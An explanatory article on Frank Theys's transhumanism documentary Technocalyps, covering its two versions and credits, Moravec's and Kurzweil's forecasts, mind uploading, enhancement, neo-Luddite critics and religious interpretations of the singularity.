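# Technocalyps: Frank Theys's Documentary on Transhumanism and the Singularity

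## What the film is and how it was made

*Technocalyps* is a three-part documentary about transhumanism by the Belgian visual artist and filmmaker Frank Theys. It lasts a little over two and a half hours, and its first known screenings took place in Brussels in May 2006. The title combines "technology" with *apocalyps*, the Dutch spelling of apocalypse. Theys asks engineers, scientists, writers and religious thinkers whether technology will produce beings that surpass humans, and what that would mean for everyone else. The film's page at Docville, a Belgian documentary festival, lists interviewees including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the historian David Noble, the Dalai Lama and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research.

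The film starts from the claim that genetics, robotics, artificial intelligence, bionics and nanotechnology converge on a common aim, which is to exceed human limits. Flanders Image, the agency that promotes Flemish cinema abroad, states this outright in its fact sheet on *Technocalyps*, and adds that the media report new findings in these fields every day but never analyse that aim. Docville's description is more cautious and refers to "what seems to be their common aim". This wording is easier to defend, because a field of research has no aims of its own. A geneticist working on an inherited disease and an engineer building a walking robot may have no goal in common.

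### The basic terms

Transhumanism usually means the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. The film's publicity uses the word differently. *TechnoCalyps*, the catalogue entry from Argos, a Brussels archive for audiovisual art, describes transhumanism as an ideology which assumes that an era is near when "humans, as we know them, are no longer the driving force of civilization". The usual definition concerns what people ought to do, while the Argos definition is a forecast. Someone could believe the forecast and dread it, or want a longer life and a better memory without believing the forecast. In either usage, a transhuman is a being that exceeds present human capacities, whether an altered human or a machine.

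Human enhancement means using genetics, drugs, implants or other methods to raise human abilities above the normal range. An implant that let its wearer hear sounds no human ear can detect would count as enhancement, but a hearing aid that restores ordinary hearing does not. Mind uploading is a more radical proposal to copy the structure of a brain into a computer, in the hope that the person continues there. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the copy would be the same person or a new one with the same memories, and better scanners would not settle the question.

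A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans drive change too fast for humans to foresee. Superintelligence could lead to the singularity because, if machines can design better machines than people can, each generation can speed up the arrival of the next without human engineers. In the film's version, according to the summary in transmediale's *Technocalyps*, from the 2007 edition of the Berlin media art festival, technology will generate higher forms of intelligent life "that will take over further progress".

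### The three parts

The first part, *Transhuman*, surveys work in genetics, artificial intelligence, robotics, implants and nanotechnology, with forecasts by the scientists who do it. The second, *Preparing for the Singularity*, contrasts the views of advocates and opponents of a transhuman future, and looks at when the change might come and how some people are already preparing. The third, *The Digital Messiah*, covers scientists who describe their research in metaphysical terms and theologians who have become interested in it. The Argos entry uses that title as its heading, but its description, taken from Theys's website, uses *The Metaphysics of Technology*, a title left over from an earlier film.

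### Theys, Bauwens and the 1990s version

Theys, born in Uccle in 1963, studied fine art at the Brussels Academy of Art and philosophy at Brussels University, according to *Frank Theys*, a biography from M HKA, Antwerp's museum of contemporary art. He began by making audiovisual work and theatre with his brother Koen, and from 1996 produced video installations, interactive multimedia and film. The subject of *Technocalyps* fits interests seen in his other work. When his gallery, Transit in Mechelen, exhibited his work in 2000, the accompanying text emphasized his interest in the utopian ideas of philosophers and scientists, and his fascination with the idea that technology can extend the body's powers. The exhibition included a film of a couple kissing, made with a magnetic resonance scanner.

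Michel Bauwens, a Belgian who worked as an information specialist and internet entrepreneur in the 1990s, also had a part in the film. He built a virtual library for a BP company in Antwerp, edited *Wave*, a Flemish magazine about cyberculture, until it closed in 1994, and then started two internet firms. In 2005 he founded the P2P Foundation, which studies and promotes peer-to-peer cooperation, where people freely join common projects without a boss. He described his part in the film in *P2P*, a 2006 interview with the journalist Richard Poynder that was mostly about other matters.

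Bauwens described a three-hour television documentary called *TechnoCalyps, the Metaphysics of Technology and the End of Man*, which Belgian and Dutch television showed in 1997-98. He told Poynder that he had co-written the scenario, done the research and conducted the 40 interviews on top of his day job, and that the strain contributed to his burnout in 1998. He also mentioned a new version, directed by Theys and due to be shown that month, and said he had taken no part in it. Poynder linked the words "new version" to a page of KVS, the Brussels theatre that hosted the May 2006 screenings, so the new version is very probably the film now in circulation.

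The interview does not identify the director of the first version. In *Transhumanist Technological Quest Is a Religious Quest*, Bauwens (2023) wrote that he co-produced the three-hour film in the late 1990s "with director Frank Theys", so Theys directed both versions. Bauwens also recalls that he was on a spiritual quest at the time while Theys was a "radical atheist", a difference that bears on the third part of the film.

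Before the first broadcast, apparently in August 1996, someone forwarded a request for participants, *FWD/MEDIA*, to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group in the United States. The request describes a documentary about a possible evolution towards posthuman or superhuman intelligence. Its makers were most interested in places where scientists had started to talk about metaphysics and religious people about technology. They planned three parts: *Deus ex Machina*, *Electric Gaia* and *Preparing for the Singularity*.

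This is almost certainly an early version of *Technocalyps*. The theme is the same, and the second part of the 2006 film uses the third title. "Electric Gaia" is also a section heading in a 1996 essay by Bauwens on spirituality and technology in the online journal *First Monday*. If the identification is right, the makers reordered the argument over the next decade. The 1996 plan ended with people preparing for the singularity, but the 2006 version puts them in the middle and ends with religion.

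### Who deserves the credit

Reference works commonly call the 2006 version a collaboration between Theys and Bauwens, but both the Argos archive and Bauwens's statement to Poynder contradict this. Argos credits Theys alone with the writing, directing, "concept, research & interviews", studio camera work and editing. Bauwens claimed to have conducted the interviews only for the 1990s version, so his account conflicts with the archive's only if the 2006 version reuses some of those interviews.

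The best evidence is the programme from KunstenFESTIVALdesArts (2006), the Brussels arts festival where the film had its first known screenings. It credits Theys with script and direction, and Bauwens and Theys together with "Concept & research". The festival co-produced the film, so its staff presumably took the credits from the production itself. Each of the other two accounts is closer to one of the two men. Bauwens was describing his own work, and the film descriptions at Argos come partly from Theys's website, so the credits there may come from him too.

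The festival's credits fit what Bauwens told Poynder if the 2006 version reuses material from the 1990s version. Bauwens could then deserve a credit for concept and research without having worked on the new film. That would also explain why later biographies, such as ISEA Archives' *Michel Bauwens* from 2011 and Shareable's *Michel Bauwens*, loosely describe him as co-producer or co-creator of a three-hour *Technocalyps*. They don't mention that there were two versions.

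It is reasonably certain that Bauwens helped originate the project and did much of the work on the first version, and that Theys directed both versions and made the second without Bauwens. The sole credit to Theys for concept and research is too generous, at least by the festival's account. Bauwens claims 40 interviews for the first version, but nobody seems to have published a list of which of these appear in the second or who conducted the rest.

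### Old and new footage

The film's cast list confirms that it contains footage from at least two periods. Flanders Image, Docville and Theys's gallery all list Terence McKenna, the American writer on psychedelic drugs, as an interviewee. He died in 2000, as the film-listing site The Movie Browser notes, so his interview is at least six years older than the 2006 premiere and may well be one of Bauwens's 40. Flanders Image also lists a "Rabbi Youssouf Kazen". If this is Yosef Kazen, the Hasidic rabbi who pioneered Jewish teaching on the internet and died in 1998, his interview must also come from the first round of filming.

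Other material in the film must date from after the 1990s version. The teaser in the KunstenFESTIVALdesArts programme includes the question of whether a mouse's brain will be able to pilot a plane tomorrow. This evidently refers to the work of Thomas DeMarse, one of the scientists in the film, though the animal was a rat. His laboratory at the University of Florida reported in 2004 that a dish of living rat neurons could keep a simulated fighter jet level. The film also includes the neuroscientist Yang Dan, who in 1999 published, with colleagues, rough images of what a cat was seeing, reconstructed from recordings of cells in its brain. Neither result was available when the 1990s version was shown.

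Judging the film's forecasts depends on knowing when they were made. A scientist who promised something "within twenty years" meant by 2016 if speaking in 1996, but by 2025 if speaking in 2005, when some of the earlier promises had already had time to fail. The published credits do not separate the two rounds of interviews. When an interview's date is unknown, it is safest to assume that it could have taken place at any time in that decade.

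### Production, date and length

The Brussels company Votnik produced the 2006 version. The theatre company Toneelhuis, KVS, the festival itself and Eris Films co-produced it, and Transit also lists the Flemish film fund and the Evens Foundation as supporters. Co-producers drawn largely from the stage are unusual for a documentary about robots and genes, but Theys had been writing and directing plays since 1992, and the festival presented his film in a season mainly of theatre and dance. The production was mostly Flemish, and Argos lists Belgium and the Netherlands as its countries of origin.

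Jay McMahon narrates the film. Francisco López composed the music and performed it live at the Brussels screenings on 26 and 27 May 2006. Hans Meijer edited the film with Theys, and Philippe Van Nedervelde and Vladimir Galinsky of e-Spaces made the 3D animation. The festival programme credits Hans Sonneveld, Chris Renson and Jan Dellaert with the camerawork, while Docville credits Phyllis Digneffe, Rian Koopman and Renson. The two lists may reflect different rounds of filming, or Theys may have revised the credits after the premiere.

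Sources also give different years for the film. Flanders Image lists 2004 as the production year and marks the film as completed, while nearly all the others give 2006. The simplest explanation is that Flanders Image, which promotes films abroad, opened its record when the film was in production or nearly finished, and that the others use the year of the first public showing. The film includes DeMarse, whose flight experiment became news only in autumn 2004, so finishing it that year was possible but would have left little time. The better year to use is 2006, when audiences could first see the film.

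The running times, which range from 150 to 159 minutes, are mostly a matter of rounding.

| Source | Length given | Total |
|---|---|---|
| KunstenFESTIVALdesArts, Transit | 3 × 50 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Flanders Image, Docville | 150 minutes | 150 minutes |
| transmediale | 3 × 52 minutes | 156 minutes |
| Argos | 52:24, 51:34 and 55:00 | 158 minutes 58 seconds |

Fifty and 52 minutes are both common lengths for a documentary in a one-hour television slot, and whoever wrote those listings probably multiplied the nominal length by three. Argos lists the running time of each of the three parts to the second, and these add up exactly to the total in its entry for the whole film, so 159 minutes is right for the copy it holds. A shorter cut may have existed in 2006, but the round numbers are weak evidence for one. Bauwens's "three hours" refers to the 1990s version and may just mean three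 one-hour television slots.

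## The argument that humans will be surpassed, and its opponents

The first two parts of *Technocalyps* present the argument that unaltered humans will not remain the most capable beings on Earth for long, followed by the views of advocates and opponents of that future. Nobody seems to have published a transcript, but most of the interviewees had explained their positions in books and papers. These are a good guide to the arguments, though not necessarily to what they said on camera.

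### Convergence

The film's premise is that several technologies share one aim. Argos's entry for part one stretches this from five fields to "all technological developments", which is too broad because it would include unrelated technologies such as dishwashers and container ships.

The premise could mean that the fields help one another, which is clearly true. Reading a genome takes fast computers, and a brain implant takes both neuroscience and chip design. It could also mean that the fields will together have one large effect, such as much longer lives or machines that think better than people. That may also be true, but it wouldn't show that the fields share an aim. Sewers, vaccines and artificial fertiliser together helped the world's population pass eight billion, although sewers weren't built for that purpose.

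A shared aim needs people who hold it and have some power to direct the work, and a few such people existed when Theys was making the 2006 version. In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited a report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which proposed combining nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science for that purpose. A European Commission expert group replied in 2004 that technologies converge on whatever goal people set for them, and that Europe could choose other goals.

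On this view the aim belongs to sponsors and enthusiasts. Posadas Velásquez (2021), in *Las tecnologías convergentes del siglo XXI*, similarly attributes the aims of very long life, superintelligence and extreme well-being to transhumanism, and asks whether the technologies could achieve them. Opponents could try to stop the laboratories if every laboratory shared the aim, but if only the effect is shared, they have to object to particular uses, and many of the scientists may agree with them.

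### Computing power and superintelligence

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known numbers for the claim that machines will overtake people. A clip from the film has circulated under the heading *When will a computer surpass the human brain?*, and the Lifeboat Foundation's 2023 piece of that title wrongly credits the whole documentary to Moravec.

The extrapolation has five premises:

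1. A brain's abilities depend on how much computation it does.
2. The amount can be estimated, at least roughly.
3. Computing will keep getting cheaper until an affordable machine can do as much.
4. Once the hardware exists, people will find programs that use it well.
5. Machines that match humans will go on to surpass them, because they can be copied, sped up and put to work on designing better machines.

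In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) addressed the second premise by estimating the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina's function is well understood, and robot vision programs do something similar. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so by this estimate matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

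For the third premise, Moravec looked for the year when $1,000 would buy that much computing power. He chose this price because nobody would tie up a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put the personal computers of 1997 at a little over 100 million instructions a second. That was about a million times too slow, a gap of 20 doublings. If power per dollar doubled every year, as he thought it was doing then, the date would be 2017. If it doubled every 18 months, the date would be 2027, and if every two years, 2037. His published forecast was the 2020s.

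If computing power doubles every 18 months, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low would delay the predicted date by only about five years. The retina may be a poor sample of the brain, but it would have to be a very poor one to delay the date by a generation.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power Moravec attributed to a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would be consistent with the estimate. This is weak support, because he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency.

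His earlier forecasts did less well. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed them himself:

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo programme | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | No new estimate given | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
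| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The first two dates depended on a government deciding to pay, and none did. The last two depended only on falling prices, and the final one has held up well. In January 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 5090, with a peak speed of about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. It cost $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. These operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, and the price excludes the computer the card needs, but the result is still close to what he forecast 27 years earlier. His forecast was less accurate on memory. He thought a brain held the equivalent of 100 terabytes, and the card has about a three-thousandth of that.

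The main objection to the extrapolation is that hardware alone does not produce intelligence. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, held in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. As Moravec recalled, McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Marvin Minsky, who is in the film, was closer to McCarthy's view. He expected machines to succeed humans, but complained in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s" because researchers had neglected common sense.

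Developments since then support Moravec more than McCarthy. Neural networks, the method behind current AI, are decades old but became powerful only when researchers could run very large ones on a great deal of data. Training them took more computing than a human brain does. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, a person's brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 200 times as many to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. New designs also mattered, especially the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Moravec had anticipated part of this, expecting large computers "at the factory" to learn from big collections of data and cheaper machines to run copies of the result.

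Ray Kurzweil made the boldest dated forecasts of anyone in the film. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. He later set the singularity at 2045, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil* he still said that people would by then multiply their intelligence "many millions fold". The 2029 forecast now looks cautious. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73% of the time.

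Later measurements bear more directly on superintelligence. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Software is only one part of mental life, so the trend does not by itself show that machines will soon be better than people at nearly everything.

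The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It also expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That is Moravec's fifth premise. The group's main evidence for it is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If these forecasts are roughly right, Kurzweil's date of 2045 was too late.

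Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked in Japan and then at Starlab in Brussels, aimed in the 1990s to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. The machine he got had room for about 75 million, and it never did anything very brain-like. He is better known for *The Artilect War* (2005), in which he predicted that people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to forbid them will fight a war that kills billions. He wanted the machines built anyway, which makes him an awkward advocate because he accepted his opponents' worst fears.

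### Mind uploading

Mind uploading is supposed to let people join the machines that surpass them. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of brain tissue, writes a program that behaves the same way, and lets the patient switch back and forth between the tissue and the program. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the program controls a new body. The argument is that no single step seems to kill the patient, so the patient must have survived them all. Philosophers often make the same argument with single neurons instead of layers.

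The argument assumes that a person is a pattern. Moravec located a person's identity in the process going on in the head and body, regardless of what carries it out. "The rest is mere jelly," he wrote. In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, the theologian DeLashmutt describes this view of human identity as one that Moravec shares with Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler.

This idea makes some sense, since the atoms in a body change over the years without anyone becoming someone else. But the patient's word that nothing has changed is poor evidence, because a program that copied the brain's behaviour would produce the same report whether or not anybody was still there. Small steps can also add up to a large change even when no single step makes the difference, as when a man gradually goes bald.

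Duplication is a harder problem. Suppose the surgeon scans the brain without damaging it and starts the program while the patient is still on the table. The patient and the program now have the same pattern, but they can't both be the original person, since they are two people who could meet and disagree. The patient would also be unlikely to agree to be killed just because the copy would survive. So having the right pattern cannot be enough to make someone the original person.

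A defender can reply that gradual replacement never produces a duplicate, but the surgeon could produce one by keeping the discarded tissue alive and reassembling it. Moravec's answer was that each copy is the person at first, and that the copies then diverge. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concluded from such cases that strict identity matters less than people think, and that having a good enough successor is about as good as surviving. That position is coherent, but it is not what most people want when they hope not to die. An essay in *Philosophy Now* flatly denies that personal identity would survive the move into machinery. That conclusion is too strong, because the duplicate case shows only that the pattern view needs something more.

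Ted Berger's work comes closer than anything else in the film to a first step in Moravec's operation. Berger, of the University of Southern California, wanted to replace damaged parts of the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories. Before the film's release, his group had used a chip to replace one stage of the circuit in slices of rat hippocampus. The chip used a mathematical model, fitted to recordings, to predict which output should follow which input, without interpreting the signals.

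In 2011 Berger's team and Sam Deadwyler's at Wake Forest tried the approach in living rats. The rats had to remember which of two levers they had pressed. When a drug disrupted the output stage of the hippocampus, their memory failed. The device then stimulated that stage with the pattern the model predicted, which restored much of their performance. In 2018 the collaborators reported that similar stimulation improved memory by about 35% in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains, on tasks lasting from seconds to a little over an hour.

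This showed that a model can capture enough of one small circuit to help it work. But the device did not read out a memory and store it elsewhere, and it depended on living tissue on both sides. Uploading would require capturing the wiring and behaviour of the whole brain. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes. Moravec's hardware estimate doesn't help either, because it was for a machine that does what a brain does, and an upload has to be a copy of a particular brain. His estimate works out at 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron.

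### Repair, enhancement and longer life

The less exotic proposals in the film would change people without replacing them. Mark Humayun's retinal implant is a good test of where repair ends and enhancement begins. A camera in glasses sends signals to electrodes on the retina of someone blinded by a disease of the light-sensing cells. The first version had 16 electrodes. The second, the Argus II, had 60, and US regulators approved it in 2013. Users saw flashes and patches of light, and some could find a doorway or read very large letters. This was a great improvement for a blind person, though still far below ordinary sight.

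Cochlear implants restore hearing, which looks like a clear case of repair. *Fighting the common fate of humans*, an essay on bionics in The Conversation, treats them as a sign that the merger of humans and machines has in some sense begun. This is fair as a remark about engineering but incomplete as an argument for enhancement, because accepting a device that restores a lost sense doesn't commit anyone to accepting one that goes beyond the normal range.

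The engineering does make the distinction less clear, though. A camera can detect light that the eye cannot, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University have connected a heat-sensing camera to the Argus II. Users who were still nearly blind could then pick out people and hot objects by their heat, which no human eye can do.

Aubrey de Grey proposed combating ageing by repairing seven kinds of damage that build up in the body, such as lost cells and waste that cells can't break down. Each treatment would be ordinary medicine, but together they would take people far past the normal human lifespan. Even imperfect repairs could hold off ageing indefinitely if each round gave a person enough time for a better one to arrive. De Grey claimed in 2004 that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60.

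That forecast cannot be refuted for several centuries, but in 2005, 28 biologists wrote in *EMBO Reports* that the programme was so far from plausible that it commanded no respect among informed scientists. None of its therapies had been shown to extend anyone's life, and the plan needed all of them to work. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest human lifespan on record.

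Gregory Stock and Richard Seed advocated altering or copying people at conception. In *Redesigning Humans* (2002) Stock argued that parents would choose to genetically engineer their embryos, one family at a time. Stock was right that someone would try it, as the Chinese researcher He Jiankui showed in 2018 when he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. This was an attempt at enhancement, because most people have no such resistance. A Chinese court sent him to prison for the experiment. Seed, a physicist, announced in early 1998 that he would soon clone a human being, but no clone followed.

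Max More and Natasha Vita-More gave these projects a philosophy. More, who led the Extropians, defended people's right to alter their own bodies and argued that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to consider what would be lost without it. Vita-More, an artist, designed an imaginary future body with replaceable parts. Both emphasised personal choice, as does the Immortality Institute, a life-extension group whose stated mission was to conquer "the blight of involuntary death". But a choice can stop being free when enough other people make it. If memory implants became common, someone who was free to refuse one might still never get another job.

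### The neo-Luddites

Kirkpatrick Sale made that kind of pressure central to his case. The original Luddites were English textile workers who, from 1811, broke machines that were destroying their trade. Sale took up their name in *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) and smashed a computer on stage in New York. He argued that technologies are never neutral. They carry the purposes of the companies and governments that build them, and they change a society so thoroughly that even people who refuse them have to live with the results. He therefore wanted people to ask who will control a machine and what it will destroy, as well as whether it is useful.

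Chellis Glendinning, who wrote a neo-Luddite manifesto in 1990, said the movement was not against technology as such. Neo-Luddites also don't have to doubt the singularity. Sale could accept every premise in Moravec's argument and still conclude that people should stop building the machines.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, has been Sale's most persistent critic. On his blog, The Technium, he points out that Sale attacked technology from a brownstone in Manhattan. The joke is fair but not much of an argument, since Sale thinks nobody can simply opt out. Kelly did better in 1995, when he got Sale to bet $1,000 that by 2020 the world would suffer a currency collapse, serious warfare between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. The editor William Patrick judged the bet and narrowly favored Kelly. Patrick thought Sale had a good case on the environment but not on the economy.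 Sale did not accept the verdict.

Humayun's implant, the Argus II, has since given Sale's side a better example than Sale's own forecasts did. Its manufacturer, Second Sight, ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting it, which left more than 350 people with a device in their eye that nobody would reliably repair. They had chosen the implant, and many were glad to have had it, but part of their sight now depended on the fortunes of one company.

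Another objection to Sale is that he had no convincing way to stop anything. A country that gives up a powerful technology may just hand it to a rival. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", thought the answer was to bring down industrial society. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995, according to The Nation's *What We're Still Getting Wrong About the Unabomber*. Two of the injured were a geneticist and a computer scientist.

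Some cast lists for *Technocalyps* include Kaczynski among the interviewees, but he almost certainly was not one. He was in custody from April 1996, later in a federal prison that tightly restricted visits. Flanders Image and Docville do not mention him, and he is not on the cast list at Video Detective, a film-listing site. The film probably quotes him or shows archive footage of him, and someone later mistook him for an interviewee.

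There was good reason to include Kaczynski, because Kurzweil had quoted his manifesto at length in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the quoted passage, Kaczynski argued that machines would not need to seize power. People would let them make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society was too complicated to run without them and turning them off would amount to suicide. In *The techies' wet-dreams* (2016), Kaczynski mocked Kurzweil and others for treating speculation as near certainty. He listed three forms of immortality that such people expect: preserved bodies, merger with machines and uploading. He predicted that the collapse of the technological system would put an end to all of them.

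The philosophy paper *The Unabomber's Ethics* notes that Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, both prominent defenders of human enhancement, have raised some of the same worries as Kaczynski. Kaczynski thought technology had made people live in conditions radically different from those in which they evolved, and he wanted to destroy the technology. Savulescu has argued that human moral instincts, which evolved in small groups, are inadequate for dealing with modern weapons and climate change, and that we should consider altering those instincts.

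## Machine superintelligence as religious prophecy

Predictions of superhuman machines often sound religious, which is the subject of the film's third part, *The Digital Messiah*. According to the synopsis at Argos, scientists use metaphysical language, theologians take an interest in technology, and a "surprisingly large number of scientific projects" have a religious inspiration.

The claims about language and theologians are easy to confirm. Kurzweil put "spiritual machines" in a book title, Moravec called the world after humans "supernatural", and the film includes a theologian. The claim about inspiration is harder to establish because it concerns causes. People who describe their technical work in religious terms may be explaining why they did it, or may only be using those terms to promote a book.

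### Resemblance, descent and motive

Eschatology is religious teaching about the end of the world and people's final fate. Millenarianism is the expectation of a sudden, total transformation of the world that ends present suffering. Someone who compares the singularity with these may mean that it resembles or descends from religious prophecy, or that people believe in it out of a religious need, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

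Comparing predictions of machine superintelligence with religious prophecy is enough to show a resemblance, provided the comparison includes the differences. A loose comparison proves little, because diet books also describe a fallen state, a discipline and a glorious new body.

Showing that an idea descends from religion requires evidence of who read whom, and some reason to think the idea would have been different without the religious source. Similarity alone isn't enough. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast, not because they inherited the shape from a common ancestor. Prophets and engineers may likewise have come to the hope of not dying independently.

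Claims about believers' motives require evidence about the believers. Kevin Kelly, Sale's opponent in the bet, suggested in 2007 that people tend to predict that the technology they hope for will arrive just before they can expect to die, which is the pattern a longing for rescue would produce. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 2012 in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and didn't find it. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away, whatever the predictor's age. Few writers who make claims about motive have tested them, and this test isn't decisive because its sample wasn't limited to people who hoped to live forever.

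### Noble's thousand-year history

David Noble, a historian of technology who appears in the film, argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology and Christianity developed together and that technology is still full of religious belief. He wrote in the introduction, quoted at length in The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology* (2011), that he meant this "literally and historically", not as an analogy.

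The critic George Scialabba summarises the history in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*. Early Christians saw the useful arts as at best a comfort for fallen humanity, but during the Middle Ages some thinkers came to see them as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost. John Scotus Erigena and Hugh of St Victor wrote that the mechanical arts could restore humanity's likeness to God, and Benedictine monasteries filled with watermills, clocks and metal forges. In the twelfth century the abbot Joachim of Fiore predicted an approaching age of the Spirit, which gave the restoration a place in history. Noble followed the theme through Francis Bacon, Robert Boyle, Isaac Newton and the Freemasons to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetics and artificial intelligence.

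Noble's evidence includes examples from spaceflight. The crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis as they orbited the moon in 1968, and astronauts carried Bibles, wine and communion wafers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Of God and the Machine* recounts. Noble also made the political argument that technology so often fails to meet basic human needs because the people who dream it up want to transcend those needs rather than meet them.

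Michael Barnes, a scholar of religion, made the main objection in his *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"* for the website Metanexus. He thought people wanted better tools anyway and then justified them in whatever terms their culture respected. In a Christian society those were Christian terms, partly because inventors who didn't use them risked being accused of magic. The horse collar and several other major inventions came before Joachim. This doesn't rule out the influence of Erigena, who wrote three centuries before Joachim. But according to Scialabba's summary, the horse collar and the iron plough may themselves have prompted the new theology, which is close to Barnes's order of events.

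Barnes also complained that Noble didn't indicate what proportion of engineers and biologists had religious reasons for their work. This is the more damaging objection, because the faith of a few astronauts doesn't explain a space programme that governments paid for largely to compete with each other.

Noble's use of Alan Turing has a similar weakness. Turing wrote in 1950 that people who build thinking machines would be "instruments of His will", providing mansions for souls that God creates. But he was rebutting the objection that only God can give something a soul, not stating his own belief, and he added at once that theological arguments did not impress him.

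The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin provides a stronger link between Christianity and transhumanism. He thought that evolution was binding human minds into a single layer of thought around the Earth, the noosphere, and that history would end in union with Christ at what he called the Omega Point. The biologist Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay popularised the word "transhumanism", was Teilhard's friend and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book. But Huxley had been calling for a religion without God since the 1920s, so he can't have taken the whole idea from Teilhard.

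### Heaven in cyberspace and at the end of time

Margaret Wertheim, a science writer who also appears in the film, made a different argument in *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* (1999). Medieval Christians believed in a physical space for bodies and a separate realm for souls. Modern science extended physical space without limit, which left no place for heaven. Cyberspace then seemed to offer a place outside the physical world where a self might live without a body.

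Edwards (2000), in a review of *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace*, quotes Margaret Wertheim's comparison with the late Roman Empire, when the promise of a heavenly city appealed to people whose society was falling apart. She thought cyberspace offered something similar to people worried about social and environmental collapse. The parallel is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for her claim about motive, since people in stable times also hope for heaven.

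Wertheim explains the differences better. Christianity makes moral demands on believers, while "cyber-religiosity has no moral precepts", and orthodox Christians have always valued the flesh and hoped for a resurrected body. The wish to leave the body behind is closer to the beliefs of the Gnostics and Manicheans, who treated matter as a prison. If she is right, these ideas can't be traced simply to orthodox Christianity.

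Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, made the religious content explicit. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he called theology a branch of physics and tried to derive the resurrection of the dead from cosmology. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is a computer program that can pass the Turing test, so a machine running the right program is that person.
2. Space probes carrying such programs will leave Earth before the Sun dies, copy themselves and eventually fill the universe.
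3. The universe will stop expanding and collapse to a point, which Tipler called the Omega Point.
4. During the collapse, life can draw on unlimited energy and think ever faster, so it will have infinitely many thoughts before the end.
5. With unlimited computing power, it can simulate everyone who has ever lived and so bring them back.

The arithmetic of the fourth step works. If one thought takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, infinitely many thoughts take ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 second. Life would seem endless from the inside even though the universe had only a finite time left. For the fifth step, Tipler argued that the number of possible human beings is enormous but finite, so a powerful enough computer could simulate them all without records of the dead.

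The main problem with Tipler's argument is that it requires the universe to collapse, and in 1998 two teams of astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up. Tipler replied that future life would reverse the expansion, but this makes the survival of life a premise of his argument as well as its conclusion. The resurrection he predicts also depends on the pattern view of identity, so it has the same problem with duplicates as Moravec's uploading.

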